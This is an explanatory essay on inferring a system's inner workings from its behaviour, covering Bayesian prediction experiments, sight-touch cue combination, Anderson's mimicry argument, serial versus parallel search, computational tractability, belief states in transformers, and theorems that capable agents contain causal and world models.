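Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, with the amount in the question chosen at random from five values. For example, some students were told that a friend's favourite line of poetry was line 5 of a poem, others that it was line 32, and all had to guess the poem's length. The researchers obtained the priors from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, and the careers of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives.

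The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal predictions for film takings, poem lengths, lifespans, film running times and terms in the House. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes. The researchers did not adjust the model to fit these answers. The results count against the view that people ignore priors, and against the view that they apply one rule to everything, such as always doubling the amount so far, which would mean expecting an 18-year-old to die at 36.

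The other three topics are less useful as evidence. On marriage, 52% of the students answered "forever", and the researchers dropped the question. They had no reliable record of how long people wait on hold to a telephone box office, so they worked backwards from the students' answers and found that a power law with a g of 2.43 fitted best. The students seem to have believed that waiting times follow this pattern, but we can't tell whether they were right.

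The students overestimated the reigns of the pharaohs. When the researchers asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh ruled, the median answer was 30 years, roughly double the true figure. With a prior based on that answer, the best prediction of a reign's total length is the years ruled so far plus about 12, which closely matched the students' predictions. To explain the error, the researchers needed to know what the students believed about the reigns as well as how long they actually lasted. Their guess about the process was that students think of modern monarchs and shorten the reigns by too little.

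The ideal predictions match the median of the group's answers. Each student answered only one question per topic, so the experiment cannot show whether any individual had an accurate idea of how film takings vary. Some may have guessed far too high and others far too low.

For the topics where the match was good, the derivation needed only public records, the assumption about the random moment and the choice of the median. It used no facts about whether the students had a distribution in mind, thought of two or three films, or wrote down a number that sounded right. It also did not use how long they took to answer or what they had learned about films beforehand.

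### Combining sight and touch

A person who looks at an object while holding it has two estimates of its size. Suppose a ridge looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51. Repeated judgements have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres by eye and 4 by touch. If the errors are independent and neither sense is biased, what is the best single estimate?

Suppose that we give sight a weight w and touch the remaining weight, 1 − w. The variance of the combined estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

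w² × 2² + (1 − w)² × 4²

This is smallest when w is 0.8. In general, each sense's weight should be proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Here those values are 1/4 for sight and 1/16 for touch, a ratio of four to one. The best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 millimetres. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 millimetres, smaller than that of either sense alone. A plain average of the two would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 millimetres, compared with 2 for sight alone, so the person would do better to ignore touch than to weight both senses equally.

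If fog makes sight less precise, raising its standard deviation to 8 millimetres, the weights swap to 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch. The best estimate of the same ridge is then 52 millimetres.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people do this with sight and touch. Participants judged which of two ridges was taller. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people judged height by touch alone and by sight alone, adding different levels of noise to the dots to make sight less reliable. From these measurements they calculated the best weight for each sense when people use both.

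The researchers then let participants see and feel the ridges together, and on some trials made the seen height differ slightly from the felt height. When the picture was clear, participants' judgements stayed close to the seen height. As the researchers added noise to the picture, the judgements moved towards the felt height by about as much as the calculation predicted. Participants were also more precise with both senses than with one, again by about the predicted amount.

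The gain in precision matters because other strategies could produce the same average. In the example with the clear picture, the answers of someone who relied on sight alone in 80% of trials and on touch alone in the other 20% would also average 55 millimetres. But those answers would vary more than answers based on sight alone, whereas the participants' answers varied less.

Unlike the film predictions, this derivation depends on measurements of the person. Box-office records exist independently of anyone predicting from them, but the reliability of sight and touch depends on the eyes, the hands and the nervous system as well as on the fog. Ernst and Banks measured that reliability through behaviour, without needing to know what produced it. Their calculation leaves out how nerve cells represent height, where in the brain the two estimates are combined, and how the brain registers that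 a picture has become less reliable, which it would have to do in some way for the weights to change.

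## Many algorithms for one function

There are at least two ways to reach the best estimate for a ridge that looks 56 millimetres high and feels 51. One is to multiply the seen height by 0.8 and the felt height by 0.2, and add the results. Another is to start from the felt height and move four-fifths of the way towards the seen height, which is 51 + 0.8 × 5. Both give 55 millimetres, and they agree for every pair of heights because they are the same equation rearranged.

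Procedures that always give the same answer can require very different amounts of work. One person might sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by starting with 1 and doing 99 additions. Another might notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and use the general formula n(n + 1)/2. Both get 5,050. If each operation takes a second, the first method takes 99 seconds, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving, so it takes three. To sum the numbers up to a million, the first person would need more than eleven days and the second would still need three seconds.

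Two systems are behaviourally equivalent over a stated range of inputs if they give the same output for every input in it. A machine that only looks up answers in a table of a hundred sums is equivalent to both people up to 100, but has no answer for 101. Equivalence also depends on what we count as an output. The additions and the formula are equivalent if we record only the totals, but not if we also record how long each total takes.

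The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a more everyday example, choosing the option with the highest expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). A person could calculate this value for every option, pick the option that pays best in the most likely case, or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. Suppose a stallholder must choose between selling ice cream and selling umbrellas, and the chance of rain is 20%. Ice cream makes £100 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, while umbrellas make £60 on a dry day and £70 on a wet one. The expected values are £80 for ice cream and £62 for umbrellas. A stallholder who calculates these values or considers only the most likely weather will choose ice cream, and one who imagines three days at random will choose it about nine times out of ten.

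If umbrellas start to make £400 on wet days, their expected value rises to £128, making them the better choice. The shortcut still leads to ice cream, because a dry day is more likely. The person who imagines three days will also choose ice cream whenever all three are dry, which happens 51% of the time. An observer trying to work out which procedure the stallholder uses would therefore learn a good deal from choices made at the new prices, but little from those made at the old ones.

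### Anderson's mimicry argument

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone cannot show the form in which a mind stores information. The argument arose from a dispute about mental images. Most people can picture an elephant that is not there, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes having this experience from having something picture-like in the brain that causes it. Some psychologists thought the mind stores a kind of picture, such as an array of light and dark points, while others thought it stores propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false.

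An experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard seemed to support the picture theory. Participants saw a letter such as R at various angles and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Supporters of the picture theory argued that if people used a set of propositions instead, turning a letter upside down should be especially easy, because they could simply swap left with right and top with bottom. But people take longer over an upside-down letter than over one at 45 degrees.

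Anderson replied that neither form of storage implies gradual rotation. A computer program can rotate a picture by 180 degrees in one operation as easily as by one degree. The picture theorists had added the assumption that the picture rotates in small steps, and proposition theorists can likewise assume that the mind changes a recorded angle by a few degrees at a time.

To show that the difficulty is general, Anderson divided a theory of the mind into three operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal code, T transforms one internal code into another, and D turns the final code into a response. Now take a rival theory with quite different codes, and let f be a rule that translates each of the original codes into one of the rival's. Different codes must have different translations, and there must be a way to compute the reverse translation, f⁻¹. We can then define the rival's operations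 as follows, applying the operations in each product from right to left:

- E* = f E
- T* = f T f⁻¹
- D* = D f⁻¹

To transform a code, the rival translates it into the original form, applies T and translates the result back. If we apply all three operations in turn, we get:

D* T* E* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

Each f⁻¹ f cancels out because translating something and then translating it back leaves it unchanged. The rival theory therefore gives the same response as the original to every stimulus, and does so through a matching series of steps.

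For example, suppose a machine multiplies numbers by 8. Given 4, it stores 4, multiplies it by 8 and prints 32. A second machine writes each number as a power of two and stores only the exponent, so for 4, which is 2², it stores 2. It then adds 3 to get 5, and prints 2⁵, which is 32. Adding 3 gives the same exponent as turning the 2 back into 4, multiplying by 8 and converting 32 into 5. Both machines print the same answers, so nobody could tell from the output which one multiplies and which one adds.

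Anderson worked through the same construction for the tilted letter. In the picture theory, the mind represents the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In the rival theory, the mind represents the letter by its lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's orientation. Under the formula, the mind would convert this description into a grid, turn the grid and convert it back at every step. But each turn changes only the recorded orientation, so the mind can change that number directly. If each step turns the letter by 10 degrees and takes 30 milliseconds, both theories predict 180 milliseconds of turning for a letter at 60 degrees and 360 for one at 120.

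The proof covers only rivals whose codes preserve every distinction in the original theory's codes. A theory whose codes omit the letter's orientation, for example, cannot mimic one whose codes include it, because many of the original codes would have the same translation. For the rivals the proof does cover, Anderson concluded that experiments can test a representation only in combination with the processes that use it.

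### Objections and answers

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support this conclusion. Among other things, he rejected the belief that a reversible translation connects the corresponding states of rival theories. A street map and a list of directions, for example, can both get a traveller to the station, but nobody could redraw the map from the list. If a road is closed, the traveller with the map can find another route, while the one with the list may be stuck. This fits Hayes-Roth's claim that representations can make a qualitative difference to performance. Anderson's condition already excludes such a pair from the proof, so the dispute is about how many serious theories satisfy that condition. Anderson believed that pictures and propositions do, assuming that a complete set of propositions can capture everything in a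 picture.

A second difficulty is that the rival has more to do at every step if it must translate a code twice as well as transform it, while the original theory only transforms it. Anderson solved this by assuming that the rival works just fast enough to take the same time. Suppose that each step takes 30 milliseconds for any letter, and that each translation takes 2 milliseconds per line. Translating there and back takes 8 milliseconds for a T, which has two lines, and 16 for a W, which has four. That leaves the rival 22 milliseconds to turn the T but only 14 to turn the W, so it must turn the more complicated letter faster. The proof allows this, but the only reason to believe it is that the rival has to match the original theory's times.

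Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading opponent of the picture theory, also criticised Anderson's argument. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn held that the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour is "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much harder some inputs are than others. For example, if people take ten times as long to sum the numbers up to 1,000 as those up to 100, they are probably adding them one by one.

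One may also object that the rival depends on the original theory, which supplied the T needed to write down T*. Hayes-Roth denied that a theory deserves equal credibility just because someone can make it fit the same results. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but he had already considered this objection in the original article. He argued that theorists seldom derive a result strictly from a representation, and more often just feel that pictures ought to behave in a certain way. When they do derive a result, they rely on assumptions about the process, so a successful prediction supports the representation and the process together. He added that the rival rarely needs the roundabout procedure, as the change of angle shows. He agreed that if that procedure were the simplest one available, we should reject the rival as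 needlessly complicated.

This concession narrows the disagreement. The proof shows that responses and their timing cannot decide between the theories if theorists may assume any process at any speed. It does not cover cases where we have good reasons to limit those assumptions, and Anderson's main reply was that in 1978 nobody knew enough about the brain to have such reasons.

Anderson did suggest one limit, that a well-designed mind should not work more slowly than it can. Some experiments suggested that people compare complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but that complexity slows them down when they compare words. If the mind used only one kind of code, people would have to be processing words more slowly than they could, which he considered outrageously inefficient.

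But he doubted that the experiments were good enough. In one of them, participants had to distinguish polygons with 6 to 24 corners from altered versions. The more complicated polygons also had more corners altered, so people could have noticed the change while remembering a smaller share of the shape. Even with better experiments, he expected to learn at most that the mind has more than one kind of code, not what those codes are like.

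### Searching one at a time or all at once

Another dispute shows that two procedures can produce the same response times without any adjustment from one item to the next. In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits, then showed them a digit and timed how quickly they decided whether it was on the list. Each additional digit on the list added about the same amount of time. Sternberg concluded that people search their memory serially, checking one digit after another. In a parallel search, they would check all the digits at once, and many psychologists assumed that a longer list would then take no longer.

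Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that this assumption is wrong if checking times vary. A person who checks several digits at once has to wait for the slowest check, which usually takes longer when there are more digits. If every check runs at full speed regardless of the others, the times rise less and less steeply as the list grows. Sternberg's times rose in a straight line, which counts against this kind of search but not against a parallel search in which the checks share a limited capacity.

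The case of two digits shows why. Suppose the time for a check follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next millisecond is the same however long the check has already lasted. If the rate is v, the average check takes 1/v, so a rate of 10 per second gives an average of 100 milliseconds.

A serial searcher checks one digit at rate v and then the other at the same rate. Its total time is the sum of the two waits and averages 200 milliseconds.

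A parallel searcher with the same capacity checks both digits at once, at rate v/2 each. The chance that either check finishes in the next millisecond is the sum of their separate chances, so the wait for the first to finish has rate v/2 + v/2 = v. All the capacity then goes to the remaining digit, whose check continues at rate v. The time already spent on an exponential wait doesn't affect the time remaining, so this is like starting a new check. The total time is again the sum of two separate waits at rate v.

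The match therefore covers the whole distribution of total times and not just the average. For both searchers, the probability that the search takes longer than t is:

P(total > t) = (1 + vt) × e^(−vt)

With a rate of 10 per second, about 20% of searches take longer than 300 milliseconds, whichever procedure people use. If the serial searcher chooses at random which digit to check first, the two procedures also give the same probabilities for the order in which the checks finish and the time between them. This match depends on the transfer of capacity. If the second digit stayed at rate v/2 after the first had finished, the average total would be 300 milliseconds instead of 200.

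The same reasoning works for longer lists if the parallel searcher always divides the full capacity among the digits that remain. With a rate of 10 per second, the average times in milliseconds are:

| Digits to check | Serial | Parallel, each at full speed | Parallel, sharing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 183 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 208 | 400 |

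In the 1970s, Townsend and Dirk Vorberg proved equivalences of this sort for wide classes of theories. Townsend concluded that a straight line shows only that capacity is limited. Flat times are stronger evidence, because under certain conditions they strongly suggest a parallel search. He complained that psychologists kept treating straight lines as a sign of serial search. Some defended this as the simpler interpretation, but Townsend warned that people soon mistake an interpretation adopted by convention for a fact.

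He also warned against confusing the equations with the machine they describe. In some experiments, the equations for serial search include those for parallel search as a special case. Even then, a parallel machine, whether made of wires, gears or neurons, still works on several items at the same time.

### Evidence that separates procedures

Two systems compute the same function if they give the same answers to the same inputs. They use the same algorithm only if they also share the same representations and take the same steps between input and answer, so any evidence that they do has to bear on those steps.

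Mistakes are one source of evidence about which algorithm someone used. Someone who sums the numbers from 1 to 100 and gets 5,013 may have added them one by one and skipped 37. Someone who gets 10,100 probably used the formula n(n + 1)/2 and forgot to halve. Neither mistake is conclusive, but each is much easier to make with one method than with the other.

To distinguish serial from parallel search, Townsend describes experiments that slow down parts of the task separately. Suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to read each of two digits on a screen, and printing a digit faintly adds 50. A serial reader takes 200 milliseconds for two clear digits, 250 if one is faint and 300 if both are. A parallel reader who reads both at full speed takes 100, 150 and 150, because the two delays overlap. But a parallel reader who divides a fixed capacity between the digits, and always uses all of it,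 also takes 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds, so this test can't distinguish that reader from a serial one.

Other experiments use displays in which every item is a target, so people can respond as soon as they have identified one. A serial reader takes as long with four targets as with one, whereas a parallel reader who checks each at full speed gets faster, because the quickest of four checks usually ends sooner than a single check would. Townsend judged that experiments of this type mostly support parallel processing. Had people not got faster, parallel processing would still have been possible, because a reader who divides a fixed capacity equally among four targets waits as long for the first one as a serial reader does. White and colleagues (2026) have extended the standard models for this task, including versions with a fixed shared capacity, to predict errors as well as response times.

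Interrupting the reader can distinguish serial reading even from parallel reading with a shared capacity. Suppose four letters appear on a screen and vanish before anyone can read them all. A serial reader will have finished some letters and not started others, with at most one half-read. A parallel reader may have half-read all four, and so will tend to confuse several of them with letters of similar shape, such as E with F or O with Q. The equations for total time leave out these half-finished states, so they could not distinguish the two procedures. However, someone who switches rapidly between the letters would make the same mistakes as a parallel reader without reading two letters at once.

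Each test depends on further assumptions. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, warn that researchers have often confused the choice between serial and parallel search with three other properties: when the search stops, whether the checks affect one another, and how much capacity the search has. Whether people search serially or in parallel may also vary with the task. In experiments by Joan Gay Snodgrass and Townsend, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but complicated ones serially.

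Looking inside the system would avoid some of these inferences, and researchers can record every intermediate value in a trained neural network. Anderson accepted that directly observing pictures or propositions in the brain would settle the dispute, but he thought such observation was unlikely. The indirect evidence he had was weaker. For example, the right half of the brain seems better suited to spatial tasks and the left half to language, which could mean either that the two halves hold different kinds of code or that they apply different procedures to the same kind.

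### Consequences for top-down explanation

Marr and Poggio could keep their theory of stereo vision after giving up their first algorithm. Similarly, a psychologist can test the claim that people give sight a weight of 0.8 without first settling which procedure they use, which may take decades. If the claim is false, every algorithm that computes that function is also false as a description of the brain. Anderson similarly argued that a model with equivalents can still be wrong, and that an experiment that refutes it refutes them all.

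A computational description cannot predict anything on which the equivalent algorithms differ, such as response times, typical mistakes or behavior outside the range where they agree. The function alone does not rule out any of these algorithms, but features of the problem can narrow the choice, for instance if some algorithms would be too slow for the time available.

For a film that had taken $40 million so far, the best guess at the total was about $60 million, which was close to the students' median prediction. At least two algorithms could produce that median. Every student might have worked out the best guess, in which case they would all have said about $60 million. Or each student might have thought of one possible total at random, with the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns, in which case half would have said more than $60 million and a quarter more than about $90 million. The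 box-office records explain the median equally well in both cases, but nobody could predict from those records how much the students would disagree.

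## What the problem reveals about the inner workings

However the students arrived at their predictions, they had to use the amount the film had taken so far. A student who could not tell $40 million from $6 million could not have given the best guess for both films. The students also had to finish within minutes. A problem therefore limits what can go on inside a system that solves it, even if many algorithms remain possible. Some of these limits concern the information the system must hold, and others concern the procedure it runs. The two are easy to confuse because finding information inside a system seems to explain how the system works.

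### Functions that take too long to compute

Suppose a woman believes her neighbour is abroad, then sees him in the local shop. She has to give up some of her beliefs. According to one theory, she keeps the set that fits together best. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and others conflict, and the best set respects as many of these links as possible. If she has 60 relevant beliefs and can keep or reject each one, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sets, or about 10¹⁸. A machine that checked a billion sets a second would need more than 36 years to check them all, and every further belief would double the time.

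This does not yet refute the theory, because there might be a shortcut, just as n(n + 1)/2 is a shortcut for adding the whole numbers from 1 to n. But computer scientists have proved that finding the best set is "NP-hard". A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no exact method for such a problem stays fast as the input grows, although nobody has proved it. A clever program might well handle 60 beliefs, but people have far more.

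A function is tractable if the time and memory needed to compute it stay feasible as the input grows. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij proposed in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that minds compute only tractable functions. Under this thesis, researchers can reject a computational-level description that specifies an intractable function before doing any experiments. Van Rooij and Baggio explain in *Theory Before the Test* (2021) that researchers can do this without knowing the algorithm, because no algorithm can make an intractable function feasible to compute.

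Their example is an animal that leaves home, visits a number of feeding sites and returns. It needs an order of visits in which the food it collects is worth at least the cost of the travel. This is a version of the travelling-salesperson problem, which is NP-hard. Van Rooij and Baggio do not conclude that the theory is worthless, only that it claims too much. They suggest two ways to restrict it:

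- The animal can plan a route only if there are few sites, say five at most. There are then only 120 possible orders, and it could compare them all.
- The animal can handle many sites, but only if each one has plenty of food. With n sites, the food at each must be worth at least the longest trip between any two places plus an nth of that trip.

The second restriction makes the problem easy. Suppose there are 10 sites and the longest trip uses 20 units of energy, so each site must supply at least 22 units. The animal collects at least 220 units in total, and its 11 trips, including the last one home, use at most 11 × 20 = 220. The animal can therefore visit the sites in any order and does not need to plan.

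The two restricted theories predict different failures. An animal of the first kind should struggle when a sixth site appears, and an animal of the second kind when food becomes scarce. The theories also allow different procedures, since wandering from site to site works for the second animal but not in general for the first. We can therefore learn something about the algorithm from an argument about the function.

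### Why approximation may not help

Many researchers reply that the mind only approximates an intractable function. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij answered them in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), citing proofs that some calculations in Bayesian models are intractable even to approximate. For example, a doctor may want to calculate the probability of a disease from a patient's symptoms, using a large network of linked diseases and symptoms. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing any smaller maximum error for every possible network is NP-hard.

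A simple method may still do well on the networks that doctors meet in practice. Kwisthout and his co-authors did not deny this, and they accepted that brains might use such methods, but they objected to treating the word "approximation" as a solution. If a method works well only for some inputs, the modeller needs to identify those inputs, and the result is a description of a narrower function.

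Approximation helps with some hard problems. When the distances between stops are ordinary map distances, a fast method can find a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest one. But if the distances can be any numbers, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a trip within a hundred times the shortest length.

Proofs of intractability concern the hardest inputs, so we can infer little from them about a system that never meets such inputs. This limit matters for a much stronger claim by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. The engineer must find a program whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. The paper claims to prove that this task is NP-hard, and concludes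 that nobody will build a system with a human-like mind in the next few decades.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are distributed, and that it ignores the biases of particular learning methods. This seems right insofar as human behaviour is one particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn than the worst pattern a mathematician can construct. The proof would then resemble the foraging proof, which holds even though an animal can find its way round ten rich sites.

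### Histories that a predictor must keep apart

The procedure a system uses must be tractable. A prediction task also limits what information the system can discard and still predict well. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer starts reading at a random point and sees two digits.

If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the 0 cannot be the random digit, because the machine always prints 0 after the random digit. The next digit must therefore be random, and the one after it must be 0. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, either digit is equally likely to be the random one. The next digit is again as likely to be 0 as 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time.

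The histories 01 and 10 give the same prediction for the next digit, but an observer who treated them alike would predict the digit after that less accurately. To keep predicting as well as possible, the observer needs the probability of each position in the cycle, given everything seen so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after each digit. After 01, the observer is certain that a random digit comes next, while after 10, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next.

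Some systems read one symbol at a time and remember the past only through their internal state. If two histories leave such a system in the same state, it will make the same predictions after both from then on. An ideal predictor of this kind must therefore be in different states after any two histories that imply different futures.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is not quite such a system, because it can look back at the earlier symbols in its input for each prediction and could in principle work everything out afresh. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore had to test whether transformers hold belief states. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from machines like the one above, each with three to five hidden states.

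One of these machines has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that the machine is in a particular state. The belief states of this machine form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. For each input, the researchers recorded the 64 numbers that the network held just before its final output, and looked for weighted sums of these numbers that gave the correct point in the triangle. The resulting plot closely resembled the fractal.

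With 64 numbers to combine, the researchers might have been able to produce almost any picture, so they fitted the weights to 20% of the data and tested them on the rest. The pattern still appeared. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

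A second machine prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched the distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next digit would have merged the states that give the same prediction. The researchers found these belief states only by combining the numbers from all the network's layers.

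This is good evidence about what information the network holds, but Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how it updates its beliefs, or whether it has any circuit for applying Bayes' rule. The problem also does not determine the form this information takes. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a research competition, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the second machine perfectly, and in his network no weighted sum of the internal numbers recovers the belief states. Training seems more likely to produce networks in which such a sum works.

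*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) later examined the procedure by studying attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier symbols. An ideal observer would update one belief state after each symbol, but the attention heads carry out a partial version of this calculation on many symbols in parallel, as their design requires. Finding this out required knowing how a transformer is built as well as which problem it solves.

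### Recovering a causal model from decisions

A forecaster can predict rain from a barometer's falling needle without knowing whether the needle causes the rain. But the causal relationship matters to anyone who has to act after somebody has interfered with the barometer. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system that makes good decisions after enough kinds of interference must have learned what causes what.

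Their theorem applies to a system that makes a decision on the basis of some observations and receives a payoff. It has three main assumptions:

1. The decision does not change any part of the environment that affects the payoff. A weather forecast meets this condition, but most moves in a game do not.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single decision is always best.
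3. The system makes the best decision after every "local intervention", and after every random mixture of such interventions, when told what the intervention is. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.

Under these assumptions, the system's decisions are enough to work out a causal model of every variable that influences the payoff, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The theorem has exceptions only in precise coincidences, such as when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but leaves its average exactly the same.

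The proof involves finding the points where the best decision changes. The stallholder who sells ice cream or umbrellas is an example. At the original prices, when umbrellas made £70 on a wet day rather than £400, they were the better choice if the chance of rain was above 4/11, or about 36%.

Now suppose that a researcher fills the sky with clouds with probability m and otherwise puts a roof over the whole street so that no rain can fall on it. The stallholder knows m but must choose the stock before seeing which has happened. If clouds bring rain with probability q, the chance of rain on the street is m × q. If the researcher gradually raises m and the stallholder switches to umbrellas at m = 0.5, the researcher can infer that 0.5 × q = 4/11, so q is about 73%. The choice of stock alone is therefore enough to work out how strongly clouds cause rain. If the researcher instead forces the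 barometer's needle down, a good stallholder will ignore it, which shows that the needle does not cause rain.

Real decisions are rarely perfect, so Richens and Everitt also considered systems that fall slightly short of the best possible average payoff. From such a system one can recover an approximate causal model, though it may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after an intervention.

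The third assumption is very demanding. A doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment may still make good decisions, but nobody has shown that any doctor can do this for every possible treatment and every random mixture of treatments. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer changes to have learned less about causes. They also expected that the first assumption could be dropped, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that claims to have done this.

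### Recovering a world model from goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues studied agents, which are systems that act on their surroundings. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and does not choose its actions at random. A world model, in this theorem, is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

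The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one place, pressing a button there and then reaching another. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices such that:

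|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an action works 70% of the time and the agent has δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth for goals of depth 101, and within 0.7 points for goals of depth 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 101 is almost five times P, so the agent may contain no useful information about that event.

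In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose it will pull a lever ten times, and each pull has a 70% chance of opening a door. The first goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the second is for it to open more than r times. The agent must show which goal it has chosen with its first action, such as stepping left or right.

If r is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses it. If r is 7, that chance falls to 38%, so the agent chooses the first goal. A researcher who knows only that the agent switches when r goes from 6 to 7 can infer that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pulls narrow this range. The agent never states a probability, but it could not have chosen correctly at every r without information about how often the lever works.

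An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs to know much less. A man with two keys and time to try only one needs to know which is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, however good they are.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

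*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. The theorem applies to a random agent only if it achieves more than half the best possible chance of success, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always achieve at least half and would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the goals can be simpler than in the original proof.

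Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of the extension. Suppose every state looks the same to the agent, as if it were in complete darkness. It can still achieve the goals in the proof by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually stumble on the lever. It needs information about the lever to choose that first action, but it does not need to plan a route or even notice when it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in the dark could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the world outside.

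Neither this theorem nor the one about causes identifies a procedure. Richens and colleagues point out that they proved only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it could not distinguish that table from an agent that plans. Any two agents that always choose alike will yield the same world model, just as one of Anderson's rival theories fits any response that the original fits.

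### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

For most real tasks, a table of every right action would be far too large to store. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins make a more general argument of this kind in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). They propose a "contravariance principle", that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. A device that only has to tell lemons from plums can measure colour, acidity or shape. If it also has to recognise lemons in photographs, under red light and cut into slices, most of those simple devices will fail. Two systems that succeed at a hard task are therefore more likely to resemble each other inside.

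Anything that can do two tasks can do the first of them, so adding a task can never increase the number of solutions. This argument does not apply when a harder task does not include the easier one, and we cannot infer from it how many solutions remain.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2014 study of vision, in which Yamins and colleagues compared many neural networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal numbers predicted how the monkeys' cells responded to the same pictures, although nobody had trained the networks to imitate cells. We would expect this if brains and networks had been pushed towards similar solutions.

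The trend did not last. Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* that newer networks, which label photographs more accurately, predict the cells' responses less well. A defender of the principle can reply that a monkey's brain did not evolve to label photographs, and that it must also manage with little energy and slow cells. That may be true, but the principle becomes very hard to test if its defenders blame every mismatch on the choice of task. Researchers also make these comparisons by predicting the cells' responses from combinations of the network's internal numbers. Like the search for belief states, this gives better evidence that the two systems share information than that they share steps.

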